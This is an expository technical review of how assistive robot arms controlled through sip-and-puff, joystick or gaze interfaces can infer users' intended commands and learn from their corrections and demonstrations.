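# Learning from the corrections of users with limited motor control in assistive robot arms

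## What a correction is and how it reaches the robot

Assistive robot arms lift, carry and hold things for people who cannot do so with their own hands. Most are mounted on powered wheelchairs, and their users include people with spinal cord injury, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and cerebral palsy. Some arms move only while the user steers. Others carry out most or all of a task alone, and the user steps in when they dislike the motion. A correction is any input by which the user changes what the robot is doing, such as a command, a push, a glance or a signal of disapproval. The robot can only obey the correction, or it can also learn from it so that the user need not repeat it. Learning is harder because the robot has to infer what the person wants in general from one small signal, which people with severe paralysis often send through devices that command only one or two dimensions of movement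 at a time.

Suppose a robot arm brings a cup to a man who cannot move his arms or hands. Without correction, the robot stops the cup 5 cm from his face, but he would like it to stop at 15 cm. He can correct it only with a sip-and-puff device, a straw-like tube that turns hard and soft sips and puffs into four commands.

### Interfaces and control modes

The arm in this example has seven joints, but the user commands only the hand, and the arm's controller calculates how the joints must move. The user has seven things to control: the hand's movement in three directions, its rotation about three axes, and the opening and closing of its gripper. *Interface-Aware Trajectory Reconstruction of Limited Demonstrations for Robot Learning* (Barsoum, Nejati Javaremi and colleagues, 2026) defines the dimensionality of an interface as the largest number of control channels that it can activate at once.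 For every interface in common use by people with severe paralysis, that number is well below seven.

Commercial joysticks usually give two dimensions of control, which *Control of a Wheelchair-Mounted 6DOF Assistive Robot With Chin and Finger Joysticks* calls their most significant limitation, though three-axis models exist. Some joysticks don't require the hand. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) used the QuadStick, a mouthpiece on a two-axis joystick that the operator moves with the lips, to drive a four-legged robot with an arm. A head array is a set of switches around the headrest. It gives one discrete dimension, so the user can turn a signal on or off but cannot set its strength. The sip-and-puff also gives one dimension. Its sensor registers breath pressure on a continuous scale, but clinical systems usually divide that scale into four commands. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home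 Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) reports that people with quadriplegia commonly rely on sip-and-puff systems and mouth-operated joysticks.

Users seldom have a free choice among these devices. Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, asked 8 people with spinal cord injury and 12 uninjured people to do household tasks with a joystick, a head array and a sip-and-puff. One injured participant could not use the joystick because they had no control of their upper limbs, and another could not use the head array because they needed a neck brace. A user's injury therefore limits the choice of device, which determines how many dimensions a correction can have.

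To reach all seven controls through so narrow a channel, designers divide them into control modes. A control mode is the subset of the arm's movements that the interface commands at a given moment, and the user switches from one to the next. Barsoum and colleagues divide them like this (taking their x axis as forward and back):

| Mode | Sip-and-puff | Two-axis joystick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward and back | forward and back, left and right |
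| 2 | left and right | up and down, rotation about the vertical axis |
| 3 | up and down | rotation about the two horizontal axes |
| 4 | rotation about the first horizontal axis | gripper |
| 5 | rotation about the second horizontal axis | |
| 6 | rotation about the vertical axis | |
| 7 | gripper | |

With the sip-and-puff device, soft puffs and sips move the arm one way or the other within the current mode, while hard puffs and sips move up or down the list of modes. With the joystick, a button changes the mode.

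The trouble with sip-and-puff control comes partly from how input is mapped to movement, as well as from the use of breath. In a pilot test reported in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020), people played two computer games with a joystick and a head array remapped to work like a sip-and-puff. With the remapping, they performed worse on both devices, and the differences in how people used the three interfaces largely disappeared.

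A gaze tracker follows where the eyes point, which gives a two-dimensional signal for a robot that moves in three dimensions. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to work around this. The robot can move in the direction of the gaze, or the user can look at on-screen buttons that each drive one movement, which is easy to learn but slow. The user can also look at an object for a set time, called the dwell time, after which the robot completes the task. Since people also look at things they do not want, any such system risks selecting by accident, which is known as the Midas touch problem. Fatigue or drooping eyelids also make the tracking less accurate. In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven, 2026), users selected a task by looking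 at a pictogram on the object, and the system identified object and task correctly in up to 97.9% of measurements. That is a good rate for choosing the cup, but looking at a pictogram does not specify how close the cup should come, so the man in the example would still need some other input for his 10 cm.

### From the wish to the record

Gopinath and colleagues model the use of an interface as a chain that starts with the user's internal state (their goals and beliefs). This state leads to the movement or mode change the user wants the robot to make, then to the intended action (what the user tries to do with the interface), the measured action (what the interface registers), and finally the command to the robot. Most shared-control systems start from that command and treat everything before it as a black box.

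The user wants the cup farther away, so he decides to move it straight back. The movement alone doesn't reveal that reason, because a person may also want the cup back because of its speed or because he wants to talk. The arm is still in mode 3, which moves it up and down, because he last used it to raise the cup. He must give two hard sips to switch to mode 1, then one soft sip, which he holds until the cup is where he wants it.

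Noise can make the measured action differ from the intended one. Breath is hard to regulate, and the same breath both moves the arm and changes its mode. Gopinath and colleagues, who measured these slips person by person, add fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw to the causes of error. If the first hard sip is too weak, the device registers a soft one, which lowers the cup in mode 3. If he gives one hard sip too many and the list of modes is circular, he passes mode 1 and lands on gripper control while the gripper holds a full cup. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018), on home use of a robot by people with profound motor deficits, also describes mode errors, in which the user gives the right command in the wrong mode. A better sensor would not catch these errors, because the robot does the wrong thing even when the measured action matches the intended one.

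Delay comes mostly from the modes. In the more common commercial version of sip-and-puff control, the modes scroll past on a screen, and the user puffs when the right one lights up. *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface* (Schweitzer and Campeau-Lecours, 2020) compared this with a version in which a short pattern of sips and puffs calls up each mode directly. Eight healthy participants, aged 23 to 33, finished three tasks in 30 to 42% less time with the patterns. The time the arm spent moving did not differ detectably, so the patterns saved time by reducing the wait between movements. With scrolling, a participant who missed a mode had to wait for it to come round again. Waiting also makes a correction late. A cup approaching at 5 cm per second moves 15 cm in the three seconds it might take to reach the right mode, so by the time the soft sip arrives,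 the cup is no longer where it was when the user objected.

The effort a correction takes affects whether a user makes it and how far he carries it. He may stop at 10 cm because he is out of breath. *Point and Go* (2025) compared mode-switching schemes and found that people using standard switching along fixed axes often struggled to find the input they wanted, with more pauses and switches than under the scheme the paper proposed. A robot could count mode switches to estimate effort, but the evidence for this is weaker for people with spinal cord injury. Nejati Javaremi and Argall found a correlation of 0.49 between the number of mode switches and perceived difficulty among uninjured participants, but only 0.26 among those with spinal cord injury. Switch counts therefore accounted for about 24% of the variation in difficulty ratings in the first group and 7% in the second.

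The missing dimensions affect the path of the motion. If he had wanted the cup back and a little lower, he would have had to move it back, change mode, and then move it down, which would have put an unwanted corner in the path.

At the end, only the stored data remains. Barsoum and colleagues work with demonstrations, which are whole tasks that a person performs through the robot so that it can learn from them. At each time step they store the robot's state, a mask that marks which dimensions the current mode allowed, and the relevant state of the surroundings. Without the mask, nobody could tell whether the user chose a corner in the path or the interface forced it on him. But such a record doesn't include the user's wish, the intended action or the breath pressure. If the weak sip lowered the cup, the record shows that the cup went down in mode 3, and anyone who reads only the record would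 conclude that he wanted the cup lower.

### When the robot is moving too

So far the user's command has gone straight to the arm. In shared control, user and robot both contribute to the arm's motion, and there are several ways to divide the work. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, describe schemes in which control passes back and forth at set points, schemes in which each party looks after different dimensions (the user places the hand, say, and the robot keeps the cup upright), and schemes that blend two commands into one:

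u_final = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot

The coefficient α runs from 0, full control by the user, to 1, full control by the robot. If the robot commands 6 cm per second towards the face, the user commands 4 cm per second away from it, and α is 0.5, the cup still moves towards the face at 1 cm per second. If the system stores only the blended command, the data will contain a slow approach, with no record that the user opposed it. Many systems also raise α as the robot becomes more confident about what the user intends, so the user's correction gets the least weight when the robot is confident but wrong.

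### Obeying, adapting and learning

The robot can respond to a correction in three ways. It can obey only while the input lasts, so that the cup moves back while he sips and returns to the planned 5 cm when he stops. It can adapt for the rest of the task, keeping the cup at 15 cm until he has finished his drink and starting again at 5 cm tomorrow. Or it can make an update, the only lasting change of the three, by altering its stored behaviour so that tomorrow the cup stops at 15 cm without a sip from him.

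*Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) discusses two feeding robots that react to the user's natural behaviour rather than to commands. WAFFLE pauses or advances the spoon according to head movement and the sounds of chewing and speech, and each response lasts only as long as the behaviour that caused it. CRAFTT adapts within the task: it detects signs of discomfort in the face, head and gaze, and adjusts its approach speed and stopping distance from the face as feeding goes on. None of the 26 participants in the CRAFTT study had motor impairments, and two of the 17 in the WAFFLE study did.

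A correction can update either the robot's policy or its objective. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does. The objective is what the user wants from the motion, written as a reward that the robot tries to maximise. The reward is typically a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a motion such as its distance from the user's face, its duration or the tilt of the cup. If the user corrects the robot for bringing a cup too close, an update to the policy teaches it to stop sooner in similar situations. An update to the objective raises the weight on distance from the face, and the robot then plans every motion with the new weight. Updating the objective gets more out of a single correction, but it is riskier because the robot may now also stop a toothbrush before it reaches the user's mouth.

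Ordinary arms already offer a modest alternative that requires no inference. The modes that Schweitzer and Campeau-Lecours list for the JACO arm include one that saves a point and one that returns to it, so a user can store where the cup should stop. But the saved point records a fixed location rather than the user's preference, so if he sits lower in his chair tomorrow, the arm will return to the same place even though his face has moved.

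The right response depends on why he made the correction. He may have wanted the cup farther away only because the tea was hot.

### Reading a preference from a choice

To learn an objective, the robot needs an assumption about how wishes produce corrections. The usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model, on which a person picks better options exponentially more often than worse ones. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to put demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and even the off switch into a single form. The person chooses an option c from a choice set, which for a correction is the set of corrections that the person is able to make. Each option stands for a motion of the robot, and each motion has a reward r. The probability of a choice is then

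P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The number β is the rationality coefficient, which says how reliably the person picks the better option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the assumption that people settle for a choice that is good enough on average: the more shortfall they tolerate, the lower is β.

In the simplest case, the choice set has two members, the robot's own motion and the corrected motion. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still treats corrections this way, as improvements on what the robot did. If the far cup has a reward of 1 and the near cup a reward of 0, a user with β = 0 chooses at random and picks the far cup 50% of the time. At β = 1 the user picks it 73% of the time, and at β = 5 over 99%. Only the product of β and the reward enters the formula,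 so a β of 5 has no meaning until the reward scale is fixed.

The robot observes the user's choice and uses the formula with Bayes' rule to revise its belief about the reward. Suppose it starts out undecided between two hypotheses, that he prefers the cup far away or that he prefers it near. Under each hypothesis, the preferred position has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0. If the robot assumes β = 1 and he moves the cup away once, its belief that he prefers it far away rises from 50% to 73%. A second correction in the same direction raises it to 88%. If the robot assumes β = 5, a single correction raises it above 99%.

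The assumed β therefore determines how much a robot learns from one sip, and a wrong value can lead to serious mistakes. Suppose the man's true β is 1, because his breath is unsteady and the modes confuse him, but the robot assumes 5. His input points the wrong way 27% of the time, and after each wrong input the robot is over 99% sure that he wants the cup nearer to his face. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a robot wrongly assumes that a person's demonstrations are rational and infers the reward poorly. It proposes learning β from the person's own behaviour, and finds that a learned β can compensate for many systematic biases as well as random noise. A learned β cannot compensate for a wrong choice set, however, and a robot that assumes this man could have made corrections that were unavailable to him will misread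 the ones he did make.

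## Recovering the intended command from a sip-and-puff signal

The stored record of a correction lacks the action the user intended, but a robot can estimate that action if it has data on how that person's sips and puffs differ from what they intend. Brenna Argall's laboratory at Northwestern University and the Shirley Ryan AbilityLab in Chicago has developed this idea over several studies. In the first, published in 2021, Gopinath and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot. Later studies applied the idea to a real arm and included people with spinal cord injury.

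### Two models for each user

A user can give the wrong breath because they forget which one a command needs, or because they remember it but fail to produce it. Gopinath and colleagues fit a separate model to each kind of error for each user.

At any moment, a user may want one of four actions: to change mode in either direction, or to move the robot in either direction within the current mode. Each action has one correct breath (a hard sip, hard puff, soft sip or soft puff). The belief model, P(i | a), gives the probability that a user who wants action a will attempt breath i. The distortion model, P(m | i), gives the probability that the device registers breath m when the user attempts breath i.

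Nobody can observe what a user is attempting in ordinary use, so the researchers used prompts. For the belief model, they taught participants which breath triggers each action, then ran six blocks of test trials. Each trial showed a picture of an action and gave the participant five seconds to choose the breath for it. Anyone who scored below a minimum standard repeated the training and the test. For the distortion model, the screen named a breath, such as "Soft Puff", and the participant had five seconds to produce it, with no feedback. Because the prompt sets what the person is trying to do, any mismatch between it and the device's reading counts as distortion. If the man with the cup gets 20 prompts for a hard puff and the device registers a soft puff on six of them, his distortion model gives that error a probability of 30%.

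### Weighing the breath against the context

Bayes' rule combines the two models with what the robot expects the user to do next:

P(a | m) = η · P(a) · Σ P(m | i) · P(i | a)

The sum runs over the four breaths, and η scales the results so they add up to 1. P(a) is the probability of each action before any breath arrives. Gopinath and colleagues calculate it by averaging over the goals and beliefs the user might have, and over what a person with those goals and beliefs would do next. This calculation requires a reasonably good model of the task.

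Suppose the man has moved the cup back to 15 cm in mode 1 and now wants to move it farther left, which requires a hard puff to switch to mode 2. A soft puff in mode 1 would bring the cup towards his face. From the context, the robot assigns a probability of 80% to a mode switch and 20% to a movement towards his face. He knows which breath does what, so only the distortion model matters. The device registers a soft puff for 30% of the hard puffs he intends and for 90% of the soft ones. It now registers a soft puff.

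| What he wanted | Context | Chance of a measured soft puff | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode switch (hard puff) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 57% |
| Forward movement (soft puff) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 43% |

The reading favours a soft puff by three to one, but the context favours a mode switch more strongly, so a mode switch is still more likely. It would be more likely still if the user didn't know the controls perfectly. If he believed one time in ten that a mode switch takes a soft puff, the chance of measuring a soft puff when he wants a mode switch would rise from 0.3 to 0.36, and the final probability of a mode switch would rise from 57% to 62%.

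The robot can pass the soft puff on, block it, or replace it with a hard puff. In the 2021 method, the software finds the most probable action and looks up the correct breath for it. If that breath matches the measured one, the command goes through. If it doesn't, the software calculates the entropy of the estimate, which is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when every action is equally likely. The robot intervenes only if the entropy is below a preset threshold. Gopinath and colleagues built one version that blocks the command when it intervenes and another that replaces it.

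The 57/43 split has an entropy of 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two options. Replacing the soft puff would be wrong 43% of the time, which is too often to justify overriding him. The command therefore goes through and the cup moves towards his face, though he can stop it by letting go of the straw.

A stronger context would change the outcome. If the robot thought a mode switch 95% likely beforehand, the same soft puff would lower that probability to 86%. The entropy would then be 0.57 bits, so a threshold of 0.6 would let the robot replace the puff with a mode switch. But the robot would also replace a soft puff that the user meant. This matters for corrections because people often make them when the robot has misjudged what they want, and a robot that is confident in its misjudgment will treat a deliberate correction as a mistake.

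### Ten people and a simulated robot

In their pilot test of three interfaces, Gopinath and colleagues also measured how long people took to respond to a prompted command, but they report the times only in a plot. Remapping narrowed the differences between the devices, so the response time depends on the mapping as well as the device. A robot that allows for a user's delay therefore can't rely on a single figure for all joysticks.

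The researchers then simulated a user who steers along a path with one to three turns. They added random errors to the belief model and the distortion model, in proportions from 10% to 70%, and counted the steps each run took. Replacing commands worked best, followed by blocking them and then by no assistance. The gap narrowed as the belief model became noisier, so the method helps a user less if they have not yet learned the controls.

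For the main experiment, ten people used a sip-and-puff device to steer a point on a screen. The paper does not say whether any of them had a motor impairment. They controlled the point's horizontal position, vertical position and rotation one at a time, each in its own mode. Each trial began in the wrong mode and had a 50-second limit. Each person completed 36 trials (12 without assistance, 12 with blocking and 12 with replacement), for a total of 360.

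With replacement, participants finished significantly more trials and ended closer to the goal. They also reported a lower workload on the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire. Trials took longer with blocking than with replacement or no assistance. According to Gopinath and colleagues, this is probably because the three modes form a circle, so two switches in the wrong direction reach the same mode as one in the right direction. Without assistance, a participant who kept switching the wrong way eventually reached the right mode, but blocking kept them where they were. Participants still rated blocking as easier and more efficient than no assistance.

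In successful trials, both kinds of assistance kept mode switches to the minimum of five, while unassisted participants made up to three times as many. This result depends heavily on the experiment's preset path, which let the software identify the best next action and treat departures from it as mistakes. It shows that the method can correct a mistaken command when the intended task is already programmed into the robot. When a user corrects a robot, though, usually only the user knows what should happen.

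### Two people with spinal cord injury and a real arm

Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall, in *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, removed the need to know the user's plan by checking safety instead. Their software predicts where each command would move the robot's hand. It passes the command unchanged unless the hand would hit a known object, in which case it treats the command as unintended and searches for another one.

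To guess what the user wanted, the software gives every action equal weight, then sets the unsafe action's weight to zero. It lowers the weight of the user's previous action after a long pause and raises it after a short one or if the previous command was a movement. The action with the highest weight becomes the guess, which replaces the known plan. The software combines this guess with the belief and distortion models and applies the entropy test. If the estimate is certain enough, the robot carries out the inferred command. Otherwise, it blocks the user's command. The 2021 system let uncertain commands through, but the newer one blocks them if they are unsafe.

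The researchers set a lenient threshold of 0.9, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible entropy. With only two options, the 57/43 split from the example scores 0.99, so the robot is not allowed to override the user. But with the four sip-and-puff actions in the 2021 study, the same split scores 0.49, so the robot may override. It could also do so when the most likely action has a probability of only 50%, if the other three actions are equally likely.

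A 40-year-old woman and a 58-year-old man, both with cervical spinal cord injuries, tried the system. The woman had driven a powered wheelchair with a joystick for 20 years. The man did not use a powered wheelchair but enjoyed video games. Neither profile includes earlier use of a sip-and-puff device. After training and prompted tests, each used the device to make a seven-jointed JACO arm take a cup from a shelf and put it down in a confined space on a table, twice without assistance and twice with it.

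| | Trials completed | Collisions | Mode switches | Time (seconds) | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, unassisted | 2 of 2 | 0 and 2 | 34 and 49 | 119 and 167 | 52.3 |
| Woman, assisted | 2 of 2 | 0 and 0 | 33 and 61 | 124 and 149 | 49.5 |
| Man, unassisted | 1 of 2 | 5 and 6 | 135 and 126 | 455 and 528 | 8.8 |
| Man, assisted | 1 of 2 | 0 and 0 | 171 and 206 | 350 and 351 | 8.6 |

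The man's collisions fell from 5 and 6 to none, and his average time fell by 29%, but he completed no more trials than before and his mode switches rose by 44%. The woman's times hardly changed. With two trials per condition, differences as small as hers could easily be due to chance.

The fall in collisions is large, but it is weak evidence that the two personal models helped. The software blocks any command that would drive the hand into a known object, and it would do so even with no information about the user's breath. To find out whether the models helped, the researchers would have needed a third condition, which they didn't run, in which the robot blocked every unsafe command without using either model.

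Nejati Javaremi and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra mode switches. The system may have been making switches the man wanted, or it may have been guessing wrongly. The shorter times fit the first explanation, and the team attributes them to quicker automatic switching. But the method also favours mode switches, because once the software has ruled out an unsafe movement, two of the three remaining actions change the mode. A wrong guess would leave the user in a mode he had not chosen, and he would need more switches to get back.

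### Unsafe and unintended commands

The assumption that nobody intends an unsafe command is reasonable when the arm is moving a cup through a narrow shelf, but it fails when the user wants contact. To drink, the man has to bring the cup to his lips, and if the software counts his face as an obstacle, it will treat the last few centimetres of the cup's movement as a mistake every time. He may also want to nudge a plate along the table or press the back of the gripper against a cupboard door.

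A user can also intend a movement but misjudge the distance, which is easy to do from a wheelchair when the arm blocks the view. Stopping the arm is then the right thing to do, but the user meant to give the soft puff. If the software replaces it with a mode switch, it substitutes a command the user didn't intend.

The second half of the assumption is that a safe command needs no scrutiny. In the example, the unwanted soft puff moves the cup from 15 cm to perhaps 12 cm from the man's face. Nothing collides, so the case-study system would accept the command without consulting his distortion model. Most errors in corrections about distance, speed or tilt likewise cause an unwelcome motion rather than a crash.

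Both participants' experience partly supports this. They found the robot obstructive, which Nejati Javaremi and colleagues attributed to the system's cautious safety rules and the users' incomplete understanding of them. An obstructive robot is a nuisance when it only has to obey commands, but the problem is worse when it also learns from them, because the log would record deliberate contact as an error and harmless slips as intended commands.

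### Prompted breaths and real ones

The accuracy of the personal models depends on how closely the prompted trials match real use. In the trials, users give one isolated breath with their full attention and no other task, whereas they make corrections in the middle of a task, often in a hurry and already tired from earlier breaths. Gopinath and colleagues left fatigue and learning for future work, so their models stay fixed after the test. They also had participants repeat the belief test until they were proficient, so its results show people at their best.

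The case studies, in which the robot showed an action and the participant named the matching breath, give direct evidence of the problem. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues report that this test confused the woman and produced a noisy belief model, yet they also describe her as having the stronger grasp of the controls. If both are true, the test measured her confusion about the task rather than her understanding of the controls. The researchers conclude that the prompted trials differed noticeably from real operation and recommend collecting the data while people use the arm.

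Small samples are another difficulty, because prompting is too tiring to ask a user for hundreds of hard puffs. With six errors in 20 prompts, the man's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. That range is wide enough to change which command he most likely meant by the measured soft puff in the example. The probability that he meant to switch modes is 31% if his error rate is 10%, and 69% if it is 50%.

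One alternative is to ask users what they are trying to do. In *Curating User-Defined Interface Maps For Robot Teleoperation*, Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed ten participants without motor impairments, aged 23 to 52, recorded movements of a wheelchair and a robot arm. For each movement, participants chose the input that seemed natural to them, described it aloud, practised it and then gave it. The researchers treated the spoken description as the intended input and compared it with the signal. Wrong activations, such as a sip in place of a puff, were more common with the sip-and-puff than with the joystick or the head array.

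The researchers then used the spoken labels to clean the data, either by deleting signals that contradicted the label or by replacing them with an ideal version of the intended signal. They trained 16 kinds of classifier to predict the robot movement from the signal. For the three participants whose sip-and-puff data had given the worst results with the arm, deleting the contradictory signals made 10 of the 16 classifiers more certain without making them less accurate. The gain may be partly an artefact, because the classifiers trained on cleaned data were also tested on cleaned data. The researchers also concede that people's sip-and-puff patterns vary so much that there is no clear way to filter them yet.

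Spoken labels avoid the artificial prompt, but they require speech from people who may have little breath to spare, and the man with the cup cannot talk while he has a straw in his mouth. In *Bias-Aware Interface Remapping for Assistive Teleoperation*, Thompson, Loke and Argall instead analysed the directions in which a person actually pushes a joystick and mapped them to the arm's full range of movement. The user then needs no mode switches and makes fewer slips that the robot must account for.

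### The 2025 studies

Loke and Argall (2025), in *Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance*, estimate the intended breath directly from the pattern of the signal over time. They use a network of gated recurrent units, a type of neural network that reads a signal step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Unlike a table of error rates, which treats each breath as a single event, the network can take into account how the pressure changes during a breath. This is useful for a sip-and-puff because a hard puff first passes through soft pressures, and the device may react before the pressure reaches the hard range. Loke and Argall also chose this type of network because it can learn from small amounts of data, which is all that prompting usually provides.

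Their model needs neither the user's plan nor a description of the task, and it works the same whichever robot the straw controls. They built it into two forms of assistance for a seven-jointed arm and tested both with participants who had spinal cord injuries. With the model, users had fewer collisions, and they preferred it to ordinary control for ease and intuitiveness.

A drop in collisions is more informative here than it was in the case studies. Estimating the intended breath requires no map of the obstacles, so if the assistance relied on that estimate alone, a collision check cannot fully explain the drop. The model also covers the harmless slips that the safety check ignores, because it can examine every breath and not only the dangerous ones. However, it does not use context, which in the example was the only reason to suspect that the soft puff was a failed hard one. With the signal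 alone, that evidence has to come from the shape of the puff.

*Task-agnostic and interface-aware handling of unintended interface operation for robot arm teleoperation*, a journal paper published online in October 2025, continues the safety-based approach with a system that runs on a seven-jointed arm and needs no knowledge of the task. The evaluation again consists of case studies with people with spinal cord injury. These studies test the system with its intended users, but they cannot show how often it would help across the range of injuries and breathing patterns among sip-and-puff users.

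### From a recovered command to a lesson

None of these studies trained a robot's policy on the recovered commands. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi, Loke and their colleagues used the estimate to control the robot at that moment. The classifiers of Barsoum and colleagues come closest, but they learn which signal a person uses for which movement, not how the robot should act in a given situation. A 2026 project reconstructs whole demonstrations, but it deals with paths distorted by control modes, not with misread breaths.

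A robot that learns from commands would probably need to treat its estimate of the intended command differently from one that only obeys. Passing an uncertain command to the arm respects the user's control, and he can reverse a few centimetres of movement. But if the robot also learns from that command and the estimate is wrong, it could bring every later cup too close. The robot can avoid this by storing the probability of each possible command, not just the most likely one.

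In the example, suppose the robot is undecided about whether the man prefers the cup near or far, and uses the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1. If it takes the soft puff at face value, its belief that he prefers the cup near rises from 50% to 73%. If it replaces the puff with a mode switch, it learns nothing about distance and the belief stays at 50%. If it keeps both readings, with 43% on the soft puff and 57% on the mode switch, the belief rises to 60% (0.43 × 73% + 0.57 × 50%). Further breaths can strengthen or reverse this small update.

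The calculation depends on an accurate distortion model, and an error that recurs in one direction would shift the belief the same way each time. Entropy would not reveal this error, because an outdated model can produce a wrong estimate with high certainty. To test whether recovered commands are better training data than measured ones, researchers would have to train one policy on each from the same users' corrections, then ask those users which robot they prefer.

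## Training on demonstrations made one control dimension at a time

A sip-and-puff recording can differ from the movement a person wants even when the device registers every breath correctly. Suppose the man with the cup wants to teach the robot to carry the cup to a spot on the table 30 cm to the left and 40 cm forward. Someone guiding the arm by hand could move it there in a straight line. With the straw, he moves it left in mode 2 and then forward in mode 1, so the cup travels 70 cm instead of 50 and turns a corner he may not have wanted. A longer task with more mode changes produces a staircase-shaped path.

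The simplest way to learn from such data is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to do what the demonstrator did in each situation. A cloned policy copies the staircase as well, although the robot can move along every axis at once when it drives itself. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, express the general problem in a formula:

(s, a) ~ φ_x(π_H(s), ρ)

Here π_H(s) is the action the person would take in state s if unconstrained, ρ describes how the surroundings respond, and φ_x is the change that interface x makes. The recorded states s and actions a are outputs of φ_x, so the robot never observes π_H directly.

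The interface affects both the demonstrations and the policies trained on them. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach an arm using hand guidance, a gamepad and gestures. Gamepad users had to break each motion into separate shifts and rotations, and wrapping a cable took an average of 65.3 seconds with the gamepad, compared with 24.0 with hand guidance. Li and colleagues trained policies on one person's demonstrations and found that hand-guided data gave the best results on two of three tasks. Segmented demonstrations can still replay reliably, though. On simple peg picking, Vanc and colleagues' gamepad recordings replayed successfully 99.2% of the time and the hand-guided ones 88.0%.

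People with severe paralysis cannot guide the arm by hand. Barsoum and colleagues therefore accept the staircase and try to repair it before training.

### Merging the segments

The algorithm first cuts the recording wherever the control mode changes. It drops modes that the user only passed through to reach another, and discards segments shorter than about a second as accidental selections.

Next, the algorithm marks which segments to leave unchanged. It protects a whole segment if the hand came within a set distance of an obstacle at any point. It also protects any segment in which the gripper opens or closes, since merging across a grasp could make the arm move away before it has gripped the cup. It assumes that the remaining segments are separate only because of the interface.

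It then checks each pair of neighbouring segments. If neither is protected, it stretches the shorter one to the duration of the longer one and combines them into a single simultaneous motion. It repeats this until no pairs are left to merge. Merged segments can merge again, so a single motion can include up to all six dimensions of the hand's movement.

If the man's cup moves at 10 cm per second, it takes 3 seconds to go left and 4 seconds to go forward. The algorithm stretches the leftward movement to 4 seconds and runs both movements at the same time, so the cup travels 50 cm in a straight line in 4 seconds instead of 70 cm in 7 seconds. Its speed along the path rises to 12.5 cm per second, which may matter if the cup is full.

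Ordinary smoothing does not achieve this, because a filter rounds off corners regardless of their cause. The best filter that Barsoum and colleagues tried saved no time and shortened the paths by only 0.5% for the joystick and 3.1% for the sip-and-puff.

### The same path from a joystick

Suppose someone with a two-axis joystick also moves the cup left and then forward. Joystick mode 1 covers both directions, so this user could have pushed the stick diagonally. Barsoum and colleagues therefore treat the corner as deliberate and keep it. The algorithm needs no special rule for this, because it never merges movements within a segment, and the whole movement forms one segment since it took place in one mode.

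However, the algorithm preserves a user's choice to make two movements separately only when both are in the same joystick mode. Raising the cup and then moving it left requires two modes, so the algorithm would merge those movements even if the user wanted to lift the cup well clear of the table first.

A corner made within one mode does not prove a preference either. Li and colleagues point out that joystick-style controllers make straight lines easy, so a user may move along one axis at a time because it takes less skill. Someone with weak or unsteady hands may be unable to hold a diagonal at all. In that case, the device allows a movement that the user can't make, and the algorithm would preserve a corner caused by the impairment.

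### Six tasks

Barsoum and colleagues tested the method on a seven-jointed xArm7 with six tasks modelled on daily life: turning a cup over and setting it down, pouring cereal, inserting a highlighter into a pipe, stirring, cutting tofu and brushing hair. For each task and device, they collected demonstrations until they had five successes or had made 20 attempts. They kept the number small because they didn't think it reasonable to ask a user with a motor impairment for more.

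The only demonstrator was one of the paper's authors. Even this expert poured successfully only once with the sip-and-puff, which under the stopping rule means once in 20 attempts. Cutting tofu produced three successes, and every other combination of task and device produced five.

| Task | Time saved, joystick | Time saved, sip-and-puff | Path saved, joystick | Path saved, sip-and-puff | Policy trained on merged data (xArm7) |
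|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 35.0% | 33.2% | 16.1% | 18.4% | failed, joint limits |
| Pour | 23.6% | 25.7% | 9.0% | 8.3% | failed, joint limits |
| Peg in hole | 17.4% | 38.3% | 13.7% | 49.9% | failed, precision |
| Stir | 21.0% | 35.3% | 7.6% | 17.0% | succeeded |
| Brush hair | 23.9% | 28.6% | 9.1% | 18.9% | succeeded |
| Cut food | 34.6% | 33.1% | 13.2% | 12.0% | succeeded |
| Average over demonstrations | 25.9% | 33.4% | 11.5% | 23.6% | |

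The reductions are larger with the sip-and-puff device, as expected, because it forces users to make more movements in sequence. But the 23.6% average reduction in path length would be only about 17% without the peg task.

The 49.9% reduction in path length is suspiciously large. If the arm still makes every recorded movement, only simultaneously, the path can shrink by at most 42%, which happens when three equal movements at right angles (a path of length 3) become one diagonal of length √3. The larger reduction suggests that the processing also removed or cancelled some of the movement, possibly when it discarded short segments. In a task with a few millimetres of clearance, a short segment may be the adjustment that gets the peg into the hole.

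### Policies trained on merged motion

For each task and device, the researchers trained a small neural network on all the demonstrations but one, then measured how far its predictions were from the held-out demonstration. They excluded pouring with the sip-and-puff because it had only one demonstration. Merging reduced the error in four of the remaining 11 cases and increased it in seven. The largest reduction was on the peg task with the sip-and-puff, from 3.776 to 0.661, and the largest increase was on cutting tofu with the sip-and-puff, from 0.038 to 0.069.

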